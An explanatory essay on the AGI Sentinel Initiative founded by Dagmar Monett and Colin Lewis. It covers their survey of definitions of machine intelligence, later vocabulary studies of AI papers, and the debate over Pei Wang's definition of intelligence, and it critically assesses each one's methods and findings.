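# The aims and work of the AGI Sentinel Initiative (AGISI), founded by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis

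## What was AGISI, and what did it set out to do?

The Artificial General Intelligence Sentinel Initiative (AGISI) was a small research initiative that the computer scientist Dagmar Monett and the behavioural economist Colin W. P. Lewis ran from 2017 to 2020. It studied intelligence in both people and machines. Monett and Lewis held that artificial intelligence (AI) lacked an agreed definition of intelligence, and that this confused researchers as well as the journalists, investors and policymakers who had to make sense of the field. Their main project was a survey, "Defining (machine) Intelligence", which asked people how far they agreed with published definitions. The answers led to studies of the words people use for intelligence, and in 2020 the founders helped edit a journal issue in which leading researchers debated one definition.

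The "AGI" in the initiative's name stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. The term's exact meaning is disputed, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart call it "elusive and contested" in *Unsocial Intelligence*. In *AI in the UK* (2018), a British House of Lords committee described a machine that can think, or at least convincingly simulate, everything a human mind can, and that might go further. The committee contrasted this with narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, and saw little to no progress towards AGI at the time. AGISI used the singular "Sentinel" in its name, and "Sentinels" is a variant.

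### The founders

Monett had worked in AI for about 25 years when AGISI began. Her CV lists a first degree from Havana University in 1992, with work on an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions by following rules. Her master's project there applied evolutionary techniques and software agents to model chemical processes. She taught AI and knowledge-based systems in Berlin from 2003, took her doctorate at the Humboldt University of Berlin in 2005, and became a professor at the Berlin School of Economics and Law in 2010. So she had met several quite different ideas of what makes a program intelligent well before AGISI. Defining intelligence later became the focus of her research, according to *Dagmar Monett*, a short profile by Applied ML Days.

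Lewis approached AI through its effects on business and work. He held a PhD in behavioural economics and data science, and a biographical note in *AI & Machine Learning Black Boxes* (Lewis and Monett, 2017) describes him as providing research and advice on automation, robotics and AI. He worked under the name Robotenomics, and the *Financial Times*, Bloomberg and *Harvard Business Review* had featured his work. His partnership with Monett partly explains why AGISI's aims range from the theory of intelligence to the economic consequences of machines.

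### The stated aims

On its home page, AGISI described itself as "dedicated to understanding intelligence in order to build beneficial AI". It also aimed to develop tools for analysing risks and benefits, and to use them to monitor the social and economic consequences of AI. In her own profile, Monett described the first aim in the same words but did not mention the tools.

That statement puts understanding before building, as does the rest of the home page. AGISI said the science of intelligence was still in its infancy, and reported that it had worked with scientists and thinkers from several disciplines to advance it. It expected benefits well beyond machines, because people who understood intelligence better would make better decisions, hold better values and understand one another better, which would improve life for society overall. That is a lot to expect from a definition, or even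 from a mature science. The home page doesn't explain how a theory of intelligence would change anyone's values, and this aim is the hardest of AGISI's to connect with anything it did.

### Why a definition?

Lewis made the more modest argument, the one behind the survey, in the invitation to take part, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*. He began with evidence of disagreement. A 2016 survey by Michael Wollowski, Peter Norvig and others had shown that people who teach AI differed starkly over what it is. Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist, had conceded in the opening sentence of his history of the field that AI might have no agreed definition.

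Lewis then wrote that theories of intelligence and the goal of AI had caused much confusion within the field and among the public, perhaps partly because AI lacked "a coherent identity and goal". *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Monett and Lewis, 2018), which reported the survey's first results, opened by stating that intelligence "remains ill-defined" and then described the confusion, without explicitly linking the two.

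AGISI set out to gather opinions from many kinds of professionals and review the literature to help create a "unified message" about what AI is and what it is for. Practitioners could then use this message to talk more coherently to the mainstream media, policymakers, investors and the general public, and to dispel myths about AI.

AGISI's argument is weakest where it links myths about AI to the lack of a definition of intelligence. Many false beliefs about AI concern what a particular system can do, and a definition of intelligence will not correct them. Someone who thinks that a program understands the documents it sorts, for example, needs to learn how the program works. Still, some confusion is about words. Two researchers can agree on every fact about a chess program and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, and an investor who hears a company call its product intelligent cannot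 test the claim without knowing what the company means by the word. AGISI's diagnosis seems right for cases like these, but the invitation contains no evidence of how much of the public confusion they account for.

A deeper difficulty is that a "unified" message may require some people to give up their goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues classified definitions of AGI and found that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. They studied AGI rather than intelligence in general, but the finding applies fairly directly to Lewis's plan, because he wanted agreement on the goal of AI as well as on its definition. If people define intelligence differently because they want different things from machines, better wording will not make them agree. A supporter of AGISI could reply that clear definitions would at least expose such conflicts, so that people could argue about goals openly. That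 would be useful, but it would not produce a unified message.

### Was AGISI a critic of AGI?

People often describe AGISI as a critic of claims about AGI, and some of its statements fit that description, as does its name, since a sentinel is someone who keeps watch. Lewis complained in the survey invitation that there were many misconceptions about the field, and both he and Monett wanted to dispel myths.

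But the criticism was mild and rather general. In the invitation, Lewis named no particular myth, and he treated the mainstream media as an audience he hoped to reach with a better message, without accusing journalists of hype. He also did not question whether AGI was possible, near, or worth building. Neither the invitation nor the home page mentions AGI except in the initiative's name.

Other statements are openly hopeful. AGISI's stated mission was to make significant advances in AI research "in order to change the world for the better", and it listed help with building intelligent machines as one benefit of understanding intelligence. These statements suggest that Monett and Lewis thought the project of AI was worthwhile. They objected to how loosely people talked about intelligence, and they wanted the field to correct this so that it could make progress.

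### Monitoring tools and black boxes

The three results AGISI presented on its home page did not include the tools for monitoring AI's social and economic consequences. They were a collection of research activities such as publications and talks, the survey, and a piece of written evidence to the UK Parliament. Monett's CV doesn't list any monitoring tools among her selected results either.

The founders did write about the problem that such tools would address. In *AI & Machine Learning Black Boxes*, published in April 2017 without AGISI's name on it, Lewis and Monett discussed machine learning, the family of methods in which a program learns patterns from data. They played on two meanings of "black box". An aircraft's black box is the recorder that lets investigators reconstruct an accident. In AI, the term means a system whose inner workings nobody can readily inspect, so when something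 goes wrong the cause may stay hidden.

Lewis and Monett worried most about systems that inform serious decisions, such as a medical diagnosis, a loan or a prison sentence, and less about those that choose which video to suggest next. They argued for transparency on the grounds that people will use a model's predictions only if they trust the model, and will trust it only if they understand how it arrives at them. Most systems built on deep neural networks, the many-layered kind behind much recent progress, are not easy to interpret. They also drew on a 2016 paper on AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what its designers intend, which argued that a system can depart from those intentions in many ways that are hard to detect.

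They advised executives that companies should bring hidden assumptions into the open, make their systems auditable, and check open-source algorithms and training data more strictly before relying on them. This is sensible advice about monitoring, and it shows that AGISI's second purpose reflected a real concern of its founders, although they were advising other people to do the monitoring.

Lewis and Monett end the article by warning against leaving a decision to a machine that is not intelligent enough to make it. This warning connects the two halves of AGISI's programme. To follow it, a manager would need a way to judge how much intelligence a decision requires and whether a given machine has it, which is difficult without an agreed definition of intelligence.

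### Evidence to the House of Lords

AGISI also submitted written evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry. In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The House of Lords' *Call for evidence* (2017) was open to the public, and AGISI's submission was one of 223 that the committee received. The committee also heard 57 witnesses in person, none of them from AGISI.

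The House of Lords inquiry is a useful test of AGISI's reasoning because the policymakers running it needed to know what AI was. According to their report, they encountered the problem Monett and Lewis had described. Respondents and witnesses gave dozens of different definitions, and the committee concluded that none was widely accepted and that the question would merit its own study. It also thought many current hopes and fears about AI were unrealistic, which is close to what Lewis had written about misconceptions.

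The committee then took a definition from a government white paper, which defined AI as technologies that perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating between languages. It added that AI systems today can usually learn or adapt. Using this definition, it produced a long report with recommendations on subjects ranging from data monopolies to schools. A rough definition was enough for the committee to work with, which counts against the idea that policymakers must wait for the field to agree on one.

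A definition of AI as whatever does the work of human intelligence is only as clear as the notion of human intelligence, and the committee noted in passing that no widely accepted definition of that exists either. Monett and Lewis could fairly have cited this in support of their own starting point. The definition was enough for the committee partly because the committee was concerned with the effects of existing narrow systems, which it could discuss without settling what intelligence is. Anyone who wants to know whether a machine is intelligent, or more intelligent than last year's, can't postpone that question.

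### After 2020

Monett later worked increasingly on ethics, independently of AGISI. Her CV of November 2023 lists AI ethics and responsible AI as research topics. In 2022 she and three colleagues published a study of the AI vocabulary in listed companies' annual reports, which continues the earlier interest in how people outside research talk about AI. A 2023 conference paper with A. Fenton has a more urgent title than anything from the AGISI years, referring to a future in which AI "benefits – rather than destroys – humanity". Monett also co-wrote chapters on digital ethics in data-reliant organisations and on the ethical issues of services that use AI. The latest work with Lewis in her selected list is the 2020 journal issue.

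## How far did the people surveyed agree on a definition of intelligence?

Monett and Lewis found majority support for one definition of machine intelligence, but nothing close to a consensus. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Of the respondents, 58.6% agreed or strongly agreed with his definition, more than with any other definition of AI in the survey. This figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because of who answered the survey and what agreeing committed them to.

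### How the survey worked

Respondents rated definitions of human and machine intelligence on a scale that ran up to "strongly agree", and could also suggest their own. In the invitation, Lewis promised to consider including these suggestions in a coming paper, alongside the contributor's name, though people could answer anonymously.

The published definitions probably came from psychology as well as AI, because Monett and Lewis cite works from both fields in their 2018 report. One is a statement signed by 52 experts on intelligence, which lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Another is by the psychologist L. G. Humphreys, who equated intelligence with a person's whole repertoire of intellectual skills and knowledge. For AI, they cite a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and a 2008 paper by Wang.

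*Intelligence Catalog-guided Tracking of the Evolution of (machine) Intelligence* (Monett, Lampe and colleagues, 2020) reports that the survey drew 567 people from more than 57 countries and more than 15 fields, including computer science, psychology, engineering and philosophy. It also reports that more than 343 definitions were examined. That is too many for one person to rate on a single form, so respondents presumably wrote most of them. If so, many respondents read a set of published definitions and still wanted to add their own.

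Psychologists had found similar disagreement in 1986, when Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts to define intelligence and got two dozen different definitions (Gignac and Szodorai, *Defining intelligence*, 2024). People who write their own definitions will nearly always differ, at least in wording. Asking them to rate someone else's is more likely to reveal any agreement, so the AGISI ratings are more informative than another collection of definitions would have been.

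### What 58.6% means

Wang's definition was the most popular definition of AI in the survey, but about four in ten people did not endorse it. If all 567 respondents rated it, about 332 endorsed it and about 235 did not, though some of the 235 may have been undecided.

Respondents rated each definition separately, so the 332 who endorsed Wang's did not choose it over the others. They could agree with as many as they liked, including definitions that conflict. For example, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems" (quoted in Legg and Hutter, 2007, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*). A program that solved very hard problems by looking up the answers in an enormous table, and never changed, would be intelligent by Minsky's definition but not by Wang's, because it wouldn't adapt to anything. A respondent could still easily agree with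 both definitions, since each sounds right and the conflict is hard to see without a case like this one.

The groups endorsing different definitions could overlap considerably. If 55% of respondents had endorsed a rival definition, between 13.6% and 55% would have endorsed both. The score measures how many people find a definition acceptable. A "unified message" about AI would need people to adopt one definition and give up the alternatives, and the score doesn't measure how many would do so.

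It is also hard to tell from a single rating which parts of a definition people accepted. Wang's definition, as Monett and colleagues quote it, has two sentences. The first gives the principle of adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. The second adds that an intelligent system should rely on "finite processing capacity", work in real time, be open to unexpected tasks and learn from experience. Someone who rated this version might have agreed because learning and adaptation seemed right, without thinking much about insufficient resources, which is the distinctive part. Someone else might have liked the principle but objected to the requirement to work in real time.

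Monett and colleagues describe the result inconsistently in their 2020 paper. They call Wang's definition "widely accepted", but write in the introduction that no broadly accepted definition of machine intelligence exists. The survey better supports the statement in the introduction.

### Who answered?

Lewis addressed the invitation to a cross-section of professionals and asked them to forward it to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested and could contribute. On its home page, AGISI described the survey as gathering opinions from "leading researchers", a much narrower group. Some leading researchers may well have answered, but the survey was open to others too, so its results can't be read as the views of leading researchers alone.

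Such a form produces a self-selected sample. People who enjoy arguing about definitions are more likely to fill it in than people who find the subject tedious, and the second group may be large. People also forward forms to people they know, which can skew the sample further. Wang co-edited the proceedings of the first conference on AGI, in 2008, and an initiative with AGI in its name may have reached that community more easily than the rest of the field. If it did, the respondents were friendlier to his definition than AI researchers at large would have been. This is only a suspicion, but the survey's design gives no way to rule it out.

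The number of respondents does little to make the result representative of the field, because they were volunteers. A result of 58.6% from a random sample of 567 people would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, but that calculation assumes that everyone in the field had the same chance of being in the sample. More volunteers would have reduced the margin of error without correcting the bias.

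Monett and colleagues compare the survey with two well-known symposia on intelligence, held in 1921 and 1986, whose 39 contributors were all psychologists from the United States and Europe. The survey drew on far more countries and disciplines, so they argue that its vocabulary may counter the bias of the older definitions. This is a good argument for using the survey to collect vocabulary, since a wide range of people will use a wide range of words. But proportions matter more than range when estimating what share of the field accepts a definition, because a sample can include people from 57 countries while most of them come from a handful.

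The published results were also brief. The 2018 report is three pages long, and Monett and Lewis call the results preliminary in their abstract. They refer readers to a conference poster for more results and to AGISI's website for the complete list of definitions. The invitation had promised a paper with a rigorous literature review. *Cognitive Biases Undermine Consensus on Definitions of Intelligence and Limit Understanding* (Monett, Hoge and Lewis, 2019), the eight-page workshop paper that came next, discusses the respondents' comments. No full report of the ratings seems to have followed. That is a pity, because the survey covered 15 fields, and a full report could have shown whether psychologists and engineers prefer different definitions and how far ahead of the runner-up Wang's definition finished.

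### Finding agreement without a poll

Ten years before AGISI's survey, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had looked for agreement by comparing existing definitions rather than polling people. They collected about 70, roughly half of them from psychologists and the rest from AI researchers, dictionaries and other collective sources. They picked out three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

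Legg and Hutter thought researchers disagreed less than they seemed to, since many definitions of intelligence, suitably interpreted, express the same idea in different words. If they are right, a definition's low score in a survey like AGISI's could partly reflect dislike of its wording. People who agreed with several definitions at once would also be less confused than they appear.

But much depends on what counts as "suitably interpreted". Legg and Hutter had published a formal version of their own definition the year before, so they weren't neutral readers of the collection. Their merged definition also leaves out the limits on what a system has to work with, which several of the AI researchers in the collection mention: Ray Kurzweil refers to limited resources including time, David Poole to finite computation, and Wang to insufficient knowledge and resources. A machine with unlimited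 computing power could satisfy the merged definition, whereas Wang's definition, the one AGISI's respondents liked best, depends on knowledge and resources being insufficient.

### Asking about ingredients

A more recent survey, reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), asked researchers about individual criteria for intelligence rather than whole definitions. Højer and colleagues judged Legg and Hutter's collection far too long to put to respondents, so they extracted ten criteria from it and other literature and added a short explanation to each. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they used social media and mailing lists to ask researchers to tick the criteria relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". They received 303 complete responses.

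| Criterion | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% |
| Adaptability | 83% |
| Reasoning | 83% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% |
| Problem solving | 74% |
| Planning | 70% |
| Perception | 63% |
| Goal achievement | 55% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% |
| Embodiment | 23% |

The top figures are much higher than 58.6%, but much of the gap could come from the difference in the questions rather than from researchers having come closer together since AGISI's survey. Agreeing with a definition means accepting all its parts and how they fit together, which is a much bigger commitment than ticking "reasoning". Although 86%, 83% and 83% of respondents ticked the three leading criteria, as few as 52% might have ticked all three. The true share was probably higher, because people who chose generalization tended to choose adaptability too, but it could easily be close to AGISI's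 58.6%.

The survey gives Wang's definition some indirect support, since adaptability did far better than goal achievement, which is central to Legg and Hutter's definition. The comparison is rough because Højer and colleagues explained goal achievement as meeting defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks, which is narrower than what Legg and Hutter had in mind, and because none of the ten criteria mentions insufficient resources.

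Monett and colleagues had blamed the lack of a common definition partly on researchers' habit of defining intelligence in terms of their own discipline. But Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between research areas in the criteria people chose. Some of their groups were very small (only eight respondents worked on human-computer interaction, for example), so they could have missed real differences. Still, if disciplines disagreed as sharply as AGISI supposed, the larger groups would probably have shown some sign of it.

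Respondents who chose much the same criteria for intelligence still disagreed about whether current AI systems met them. Only 29% of respondents thought that current systems based on large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, were intelligent. About 56% of students agreed that they were, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Between 54% and 59% of respondents found the systems lacking in each of the three leading criteria. Agreeing on a definition would therefore not have settled this part of the dispute. These answers concern the systems of late 2024 and are a poor guide to what researchers would think of today's.

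Højer and colleagues acknowledge that their sample, like AGISI's, was self-selected, and that it leaned towards Western academics. They report that many people gave up when the questions moved from their background to intelligence. They suggest that even researchers who volunteer for such a survey may find it hard to specify what they mean by "intelligence". Some of those who gave up may just have been short of time.

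Lists of criteria are easier to agree on, but they may not be definitions. Gignac and Szodorai object that the statement with 52 signatories gives examples of what falls under intelligence without an overall concept from which a reader could work out what else belongs there. A list may be enough for measurement. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Legg, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and propose testing a system on each one to profile its strengths and weaknesses.

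### What later authors took from it

Monett and Lewis wanted their survey to help create an agreed definition, but later authors have cited it mostly as evidence that there isn't one. Wang does this too, although his own definition came first in the survey and he could have cited that result to support it. He opens a paper defending his definition by observing that AI has no widely accepted definition, and lists Monett and Lewis's report among his references for this.

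Gignac and Szodorai cite the 2018 report to show that there are a great many definitions of AI. They class it with Legg and Hutter's collection as a comprehensive review, though it is only three pages of preliminary results. The survey forms part of their case for proposing another definition. They criticize Wang's definition because too many different things can help a system adapt, and instead define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal.

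Other researchers have overlooked the AGISI survey. Højer and colleagues do not cite it, and describe their own survey as, to the best of their knowledge, the most comprehensive effort so far to clarify what experts currently mean by intelligence. AGISI's survey had nearly twice as many respondents, though many of them may not have been experts. *Defining Artificial Intelligence!* (Samuel, 2026) presents a project to collect definitions from more than 100 scholars and practitioners around the world, because common definitions are still lacking "in spite of many efforts".

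## What did AGISI's founders learn from the words people use for intelligence?

AGISI's survey collected hundreds of definitions of intelligence and comments on them, and Monett began analyzing this text in 2019. She and various co-authors studied why people disagreed, which words they used for intelligence, and how often those words appeared in AI research. Their clearest finding was that papers at a leading AI conference came to use "learn", "adapt" and "predict" more, and "reason", "think" and "perceive" less. This probably reflects a change in what researchers worked on, but it is much weaker evidence that their idea of intelligence had changed.

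Lewis co-wrote only the first of the four studies, on cognitive biases. In the 2020 study of AI papers, Monett listed AGISI as her second affiliation, after the Berlin School of Economics and Law, and her three co-authors did not list it. In the last study, published in 2021, no author listed AGISI. So this line of work increasingly became Monett's own project, with help from her students.

### Biased, or just in disagreement?

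A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to misjudge things, such as by giving too much weight to the first number one hears. In the 2019 workshop paper, Monett, Luisa Hoge and Lewis argued that such biases undermine consensus on definitions of intelligence and limit understanding. This diagnosis is more pessimistic than the one in the survey invitation, because a clear definition should help if people disagree for lack of one, but people who are biased may reject even a good definition.

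The paper draws on respondents' comments about definitions, and it is hard to see how a comment alone could establish a bias. Suppose a roboticist writes that a definition is useless because it doesn't mention having a body. She would write the same comment whether she was overrating what is familiar from her own work or had concluded after years of thought that intelligence requires a body, which is a respectable position in philosophy and robotics.

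Calling a judgement biased requires a standard for the right judgement. Joseph Weizenbaum observed in 1966 that people readily credit a conversational partner, even a simple chatbot, with background knowledge and reasoning ability. In the chatbot's case, anyone who reads its code can see that they are wrong. There is no similar way to check whether a definition of intelligence is correct, which is why the survey was needed.

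Researchers could get around this with an experiment that randomly assigns people to two groups and shows both the same definition. One group could see it under a famous name and the other with no name, or one could see it at the top of the list and the other at the bottom. Since neither the name nor the position affects a definition's merits, a difference in the average ratings would reveal a bias, even if nobody knew which definition was right.

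Psychologists' names for biases also explain less than they seem to. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of research in a neighbouring field, quotes the complaint that one-word labels such as "anchoring" are vague and "say nothing about the processes underlying judgment". It adds that researchers have mostly studied each bias in isolation and use the terms inconsistently. Labelling the roboticist's comment with the name of a bias therefore classifies it at best, and doesn't explain why she wrote it.

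Even if many respondents were biased, their biases may not have caused the disagreement, since people with different goals may disagree without any bias. Biases can also produce agreement. If people tend to approve of definitions that sound scholarly or familiar, bias may explain some of the support for the survey's most popular definition.

Monett seems to have put less weight on this explanation later. The 2020 paper lists reasons why nobody had tracked the language of intelligence. They include media hype, which divides the community and diverts investment, but not cognitive biases. However, the paper says the list is incomplete, and it does include the habit of defining intelligence through one's own discipline, which could count as a bias.

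### The intelligence catalog

Monett and Winkler (2019) presented an intelligence catalog, a list of words for capabilities, in *Using AI to Understand Intelligence* at a workshop on natural language processing in Italy. They extracted the words from the definitions that AGISI had collected in its survey and from the comments on them. The catalog includes "learn", "adapt", "predict", "reason", "perceive", "think", "act" and "communicate".

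The computer scientist Patrick Winston defined AI as the study of the computations that "make it possible to perceive, reason, and act". Extracting a list of capabilities from this definition would keep the three verbs but lose the idea that computations make them possible. The list would also not show that Winston wanted all three together.

This loss can matter a great deal. One person might define an intelligent system as one that learns quickly from very few examples, and another as one that can learn anything given enough data. These definitions would rank systems quite differently, but both add "learn" to the list. Comments raise a further problem because people often use them to object. A respondent who writes that intelligence has nothing to do with communicating still adds "communicate" to the list.

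Monett and Winkler had also begun to analyse the contexts in which words occur and their relative importance within definitions, which would help with both problems. But the catalog reused in the next study was only a list of search terms.

### Counting words in AI papers

In the 2020 study, Monett, Niklas Lampe, Max Ehrlicher-Schmidt and Nikolaj Bewer used the catalog to follow the language of AI research over time. They believed nobody had tracked the terminology of intelligence this way before. They hoped journalists, politicians and regulators would learn which terms AI researchers prefer, and that a common language would help people in different disciplines talk to each other.

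They took a second set of words from the attributes that Sternberg and Detterman had compiled from the definitions in the psychologists' symposia of 1921 and 1986. The 1921 contributors emphasised adaptation, the ability to learn, and higher abilities such as problem solving, decision making and abstract reasoning. The 1986 contributors used more attributes overall, including the speed of mental processing, knowledge, and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking).

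Monett and colleagues describe the focus as moving from the "prediction of behavior" in 1921 to the "understanding of behavior" in 1986, and then to the "computation of intelligence" in the AGISI survey. The 1921 and 1986 views both came from psychologists. The later shift to computation may have little to do with the passage of time, since AGISI also asked computer scientists and engineers, who would probably have talked about computation in 1986 too.

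The study's figures are easy to confuse, because the researchers collected far more than they analysed.

| Papers | What the researchers did with them |
|---|---|
| More than 1.6 million | Collected records, most of them only titles, from every field on a large preprint server |
| 146,585 | Analysed metadata: titles, in most cases with keywords or abstracts |
| 9,879 | Analysed the full text of papers from one conference |

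The introduction describes an "exhaustive analysis" of the 1.6 million, but the results are based on the two smaller sets. Over three quarters of the 146,585 records came from AITopics, a database run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, with entries dating back to 1903. The full texts came from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main conferences, and dated from 1997 to 2020.

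For each year, a program counted the metadata records that contained each catalog word and divided the count by the number of papers from that year. Without this division, nearly every word would have seemed to be on the rise, because the number of papers grew almost exponentially after 2010. For the IJCAI papers, a simpler program extracted the text and calculated how often each word occurred.

In the AITopics metadata, "learn" was rarest during the two AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest that the study dates to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. It became more common from the 1990s on. In the IJCAI texts, "act", "communicate", "perceive", "reason" and "think" became less common, while "adapt", "learn" and "predict" became more common.

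The second result can't confirm the first, because the IJCAI texts begin four years after the second winter ended. The pattern in the winters could also come partly from the database. If fewer of the older records include an abstract, "learn" had fewer places to appear in them, regardless of what researchers were interested in.

### Why did "reason" decline?

Monett and colleagues suggest that words such as "perceive", "reason" and "act", once central to definitions like Winston's, may be losing importance in the vocabulary of machine intelligence. They suspect the cause is the "AI effect", a term they take from the writer Pamela McCorduck for people's habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

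The AI effect doesn't fit the results very well. By 2020, machines had become much better at learning from data and predicting, but had made less progress at anything most people would have called thinking. If researchers stop using words for abilities that machines have acquired, "learn" and "predict" should have been among the first words they dropped, but their use rose. "Perceive" fits better, since image recognition had improved greatly by then.

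A simpler explanation is that the mix of papers changed. Suppose a conference has 100 papers, 20 about machine learning and 80 about other subjects, such as logic and planning. Every machine learning paper contains the word "learn", and so do a quarter of the others. Half of the others contain "reason", and for simplicity none of the machine learning papers do. Each word then appears in 40 papers.

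Some years later the conference again has 100 papers, but now 60 are about machine learning. Authors in each group write exactly as they did before. The number of papers using "learn" has risen sharply to 70 and the number using "reason" has halved to 20, though nobody has changed their mind about what intelligence is. Dividing by the number of papers doesn't correct for this, because the total was the same in both years.

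AI research shifted heavily towards machine learning during the period of the study, which almost certainly explains some of the trend. The counts are a useful record of that shift, but most conference papers don't define intelligence. An author who writes that a program learns the weights of a neural network is describing a method, and may have no view on whether learning is essential to intelligence.

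When Højer and colleagues later surveyed researchers, in 2024 and 2025, the researchers chose reasoning as a criterion for intelligence as often as adaptability. If "reason" had been fading from the concept as it faded from the IJCAI papers, they should have chosen reasoning much less often. The comparison is only suggestive, because the survey covered a different group of people and interest in reasoning may have revived in between. "Learn" and "adapt" aren't new to the concept either, since psychologists were already emphasising both in 1921.

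### Words that change their meaning

One of the paper's anonymous reviewers objected that the study ignored changes in English and in the meanings of words, especially within AI. The objection is serious because "learn" may have meant acquiring a rule in one decade and adjusting millions of numbers in another, and the count would treat the two as the same. A program that matches words without regard to meaning also misses simpler differences, such as that between "reason" as something a machine does and "reason" in the phrase "for this reason".

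Monett and colleagues agreed with the reviewer and listed the problem among their limitations. They replied that their work would make such a study easier, particularly once they had added the analysis of meaning they were working on, because researchers could see the contexts in which people used each word. Until someone has looked at those contexts, a falling count for "reason" could mean that researchers lost interest in reasoning, found other words for it, or wrote "for this reason" less often.

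The authors also point out that their sources cover short periods. The preprints go back only to 1993, the metadata from the two big general conferences to 1997, and their proceedings from the main European conference to 2000, although AI is decades older. They left out NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference with papers available from 1987, because it neglects other parts of AI, and planned to add it later. Adding it would lengthen the record but tilt the mix of papers further towards machine learning.

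They also wanted to include psychology and neuroscience in future work, because they believed those fields had more consensus on the vocabulary of intelligence than AI did. But the experts in the 1986 symposium, one of their own sources, couldn't agree on a definition of intelligence either. Psychologists may share a vocabulary and still disagree about how to define intelligence, and the same may be true of AI researchers.

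### The Intelligence Corpus

In the last study, *The Intelligence Corpus*, Monett, Hoge and colleagues (2021) returned from single words to whole definitions, and described how they annotated a few hundred definitions of human and machine intelligence. They presented it at an education conference in November 2021, though Monett's CV lists AGISI as ending in 2020.

Undergraduate computer science students, guided by faculty, annotated the definitions for their final-year research projects. They systematically analysed and commented on each definition's properties, using a set of quality criteria for definitions. An annotated definition keeps the connections between words that a catalog drops. It is also certain to be about intelligence, while a conference paper containing the word "learn" may not be. With enough dated definitions, a researcher could test directly whether the concept of intelligence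 has changed.

The reliability of the labels depends on whether two students would give the same definition the same label. Students can agree much more easily on whether a definition mentions learning than on whether it is clear. Written guidelines, which the paper also covers, help but can't remove the need for judgement.

In the survey invitation, Lewis had said he wanted a unified message about what AI is. Monett, Hoge and colleagues had a different purpose. They observed that a lack of consensus on intelligence had persisted almost constantly for centuries, and proposed teaching people to live with it. They said students and decision makers should be introduced to definitions of intelligence, understand them, and be able to discuss their limitations critically, preferably as part of their degree programmes. Teachers can do this with definitions that contradict each other, and the contradictions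 may even improve the teaching.

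## Did leading researchers accept the definition that the survey ranked first?

Leading researchers disagreed about Wang's definition when the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* invited them to assess it. One commentator called it the most important definition proposed so far, others wanted to amend it, and some preferred a rival or doubted that intelligence was one thing. Their reasons are more informative about the definition than its 58.6% endorsement in AGISI's survey, because the commentators were responding to Wang's full defence of it.

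### What makes a definition good?

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, began that defence by distinguishing dictionary definitions, which record how people already use a word, from working definitions, which propose a use to guide research. He wrote that surveys can establish a dictionary definition, while a working definition starts with a single researcher or team and may or may not catch on. If he is right, any level of support in AGISI's survey could show at most that his definition was close to what people already meant, not that it was a good working definition.

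Closeness to common usage is only one of the four tests that Wang set. He took them from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had used them to define probability:

- **Common usage.** The definition must cover an ordinary person and leave room for intelligent animals and machines, but exclude things that hardly anyone calls intelligent, such as a conventional sorting program.
- **A sharp boundary.** It should not explain intelligence through words that are just as vague, such as "mind" or "thinking".
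- **Fruitfulness.** It should tell someone building a system which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore.
- **Simplicity.** A simpler concept is easier to use.

These tests can conflict, and Wang accepts that researchers weigh them subjectively. Two people could apply all four carefully and still choose different definitions.

Wang then sorted existing approaches by what they require a machine to have in common with a person. He described both the machine and the person as agents with streams of inputs, internal states and actions.

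| Approach | What must be similar | Wang's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and actions, as in a simulated brain | Too closely tied to humans |
| Behaviour | Inputs and actions, as in a machine that can pass for a person | Too closely tied to humans |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems | No clear way to say which problems need intelligence |
| Function | The way each ability, such as planning, turns a problem into a solution | Abilities built separately are hard to combine |
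| Principle | The way a whole life's experience shapes behaviour | Many researchers doubt that such a principle exists |

His own definition belongs in the last row. He argued that the five approaches lead to different machines, and that no single machine can satisfy all of them equally. He therefore rejected the idea that they are parts of one picture, like the blind men's reports of an elephant.

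### What does "insufficient knowledge and resources" require?

Wang calls a system intelligent if it can adapt to its environment despite having insufficient knowledge and resources. Knowledge is sufficient if the system has a perfect procedure for solving its problem, and resources are sufficient if it has what it needs, mainly time, to run that procedure. A system without enough of either must meet three requirements. It must be finite, and manage its limited speed and memory rather than merely use them up. It must work in real time, because new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be useless. It must also be open, with no advance restrictions on what it may be told or asked to do.

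A program that sorts a list of numbers meets none of these requirements in the intended sense. Its programmer gave it a procedure that works for every list, and the computer has time to finish. Halving the time would not make the program intelligent, because it would stop with the list half sorted.

Suppose a program has to sort a hospital's incoming messages by urgency. New messages arrive while it is still working on old ones, some describe problems that nobody foresaw, and a correct ranking is useless if it comes after the patient has collapsed. Nobody has a rule that ranks every message correctly. The program must decide how long to spend on each message, judge it by similar past messages, and change its approach when a nurse corrects it. If it can also take on quite different tasks when asked, it is the kind of system Wang has in mind.

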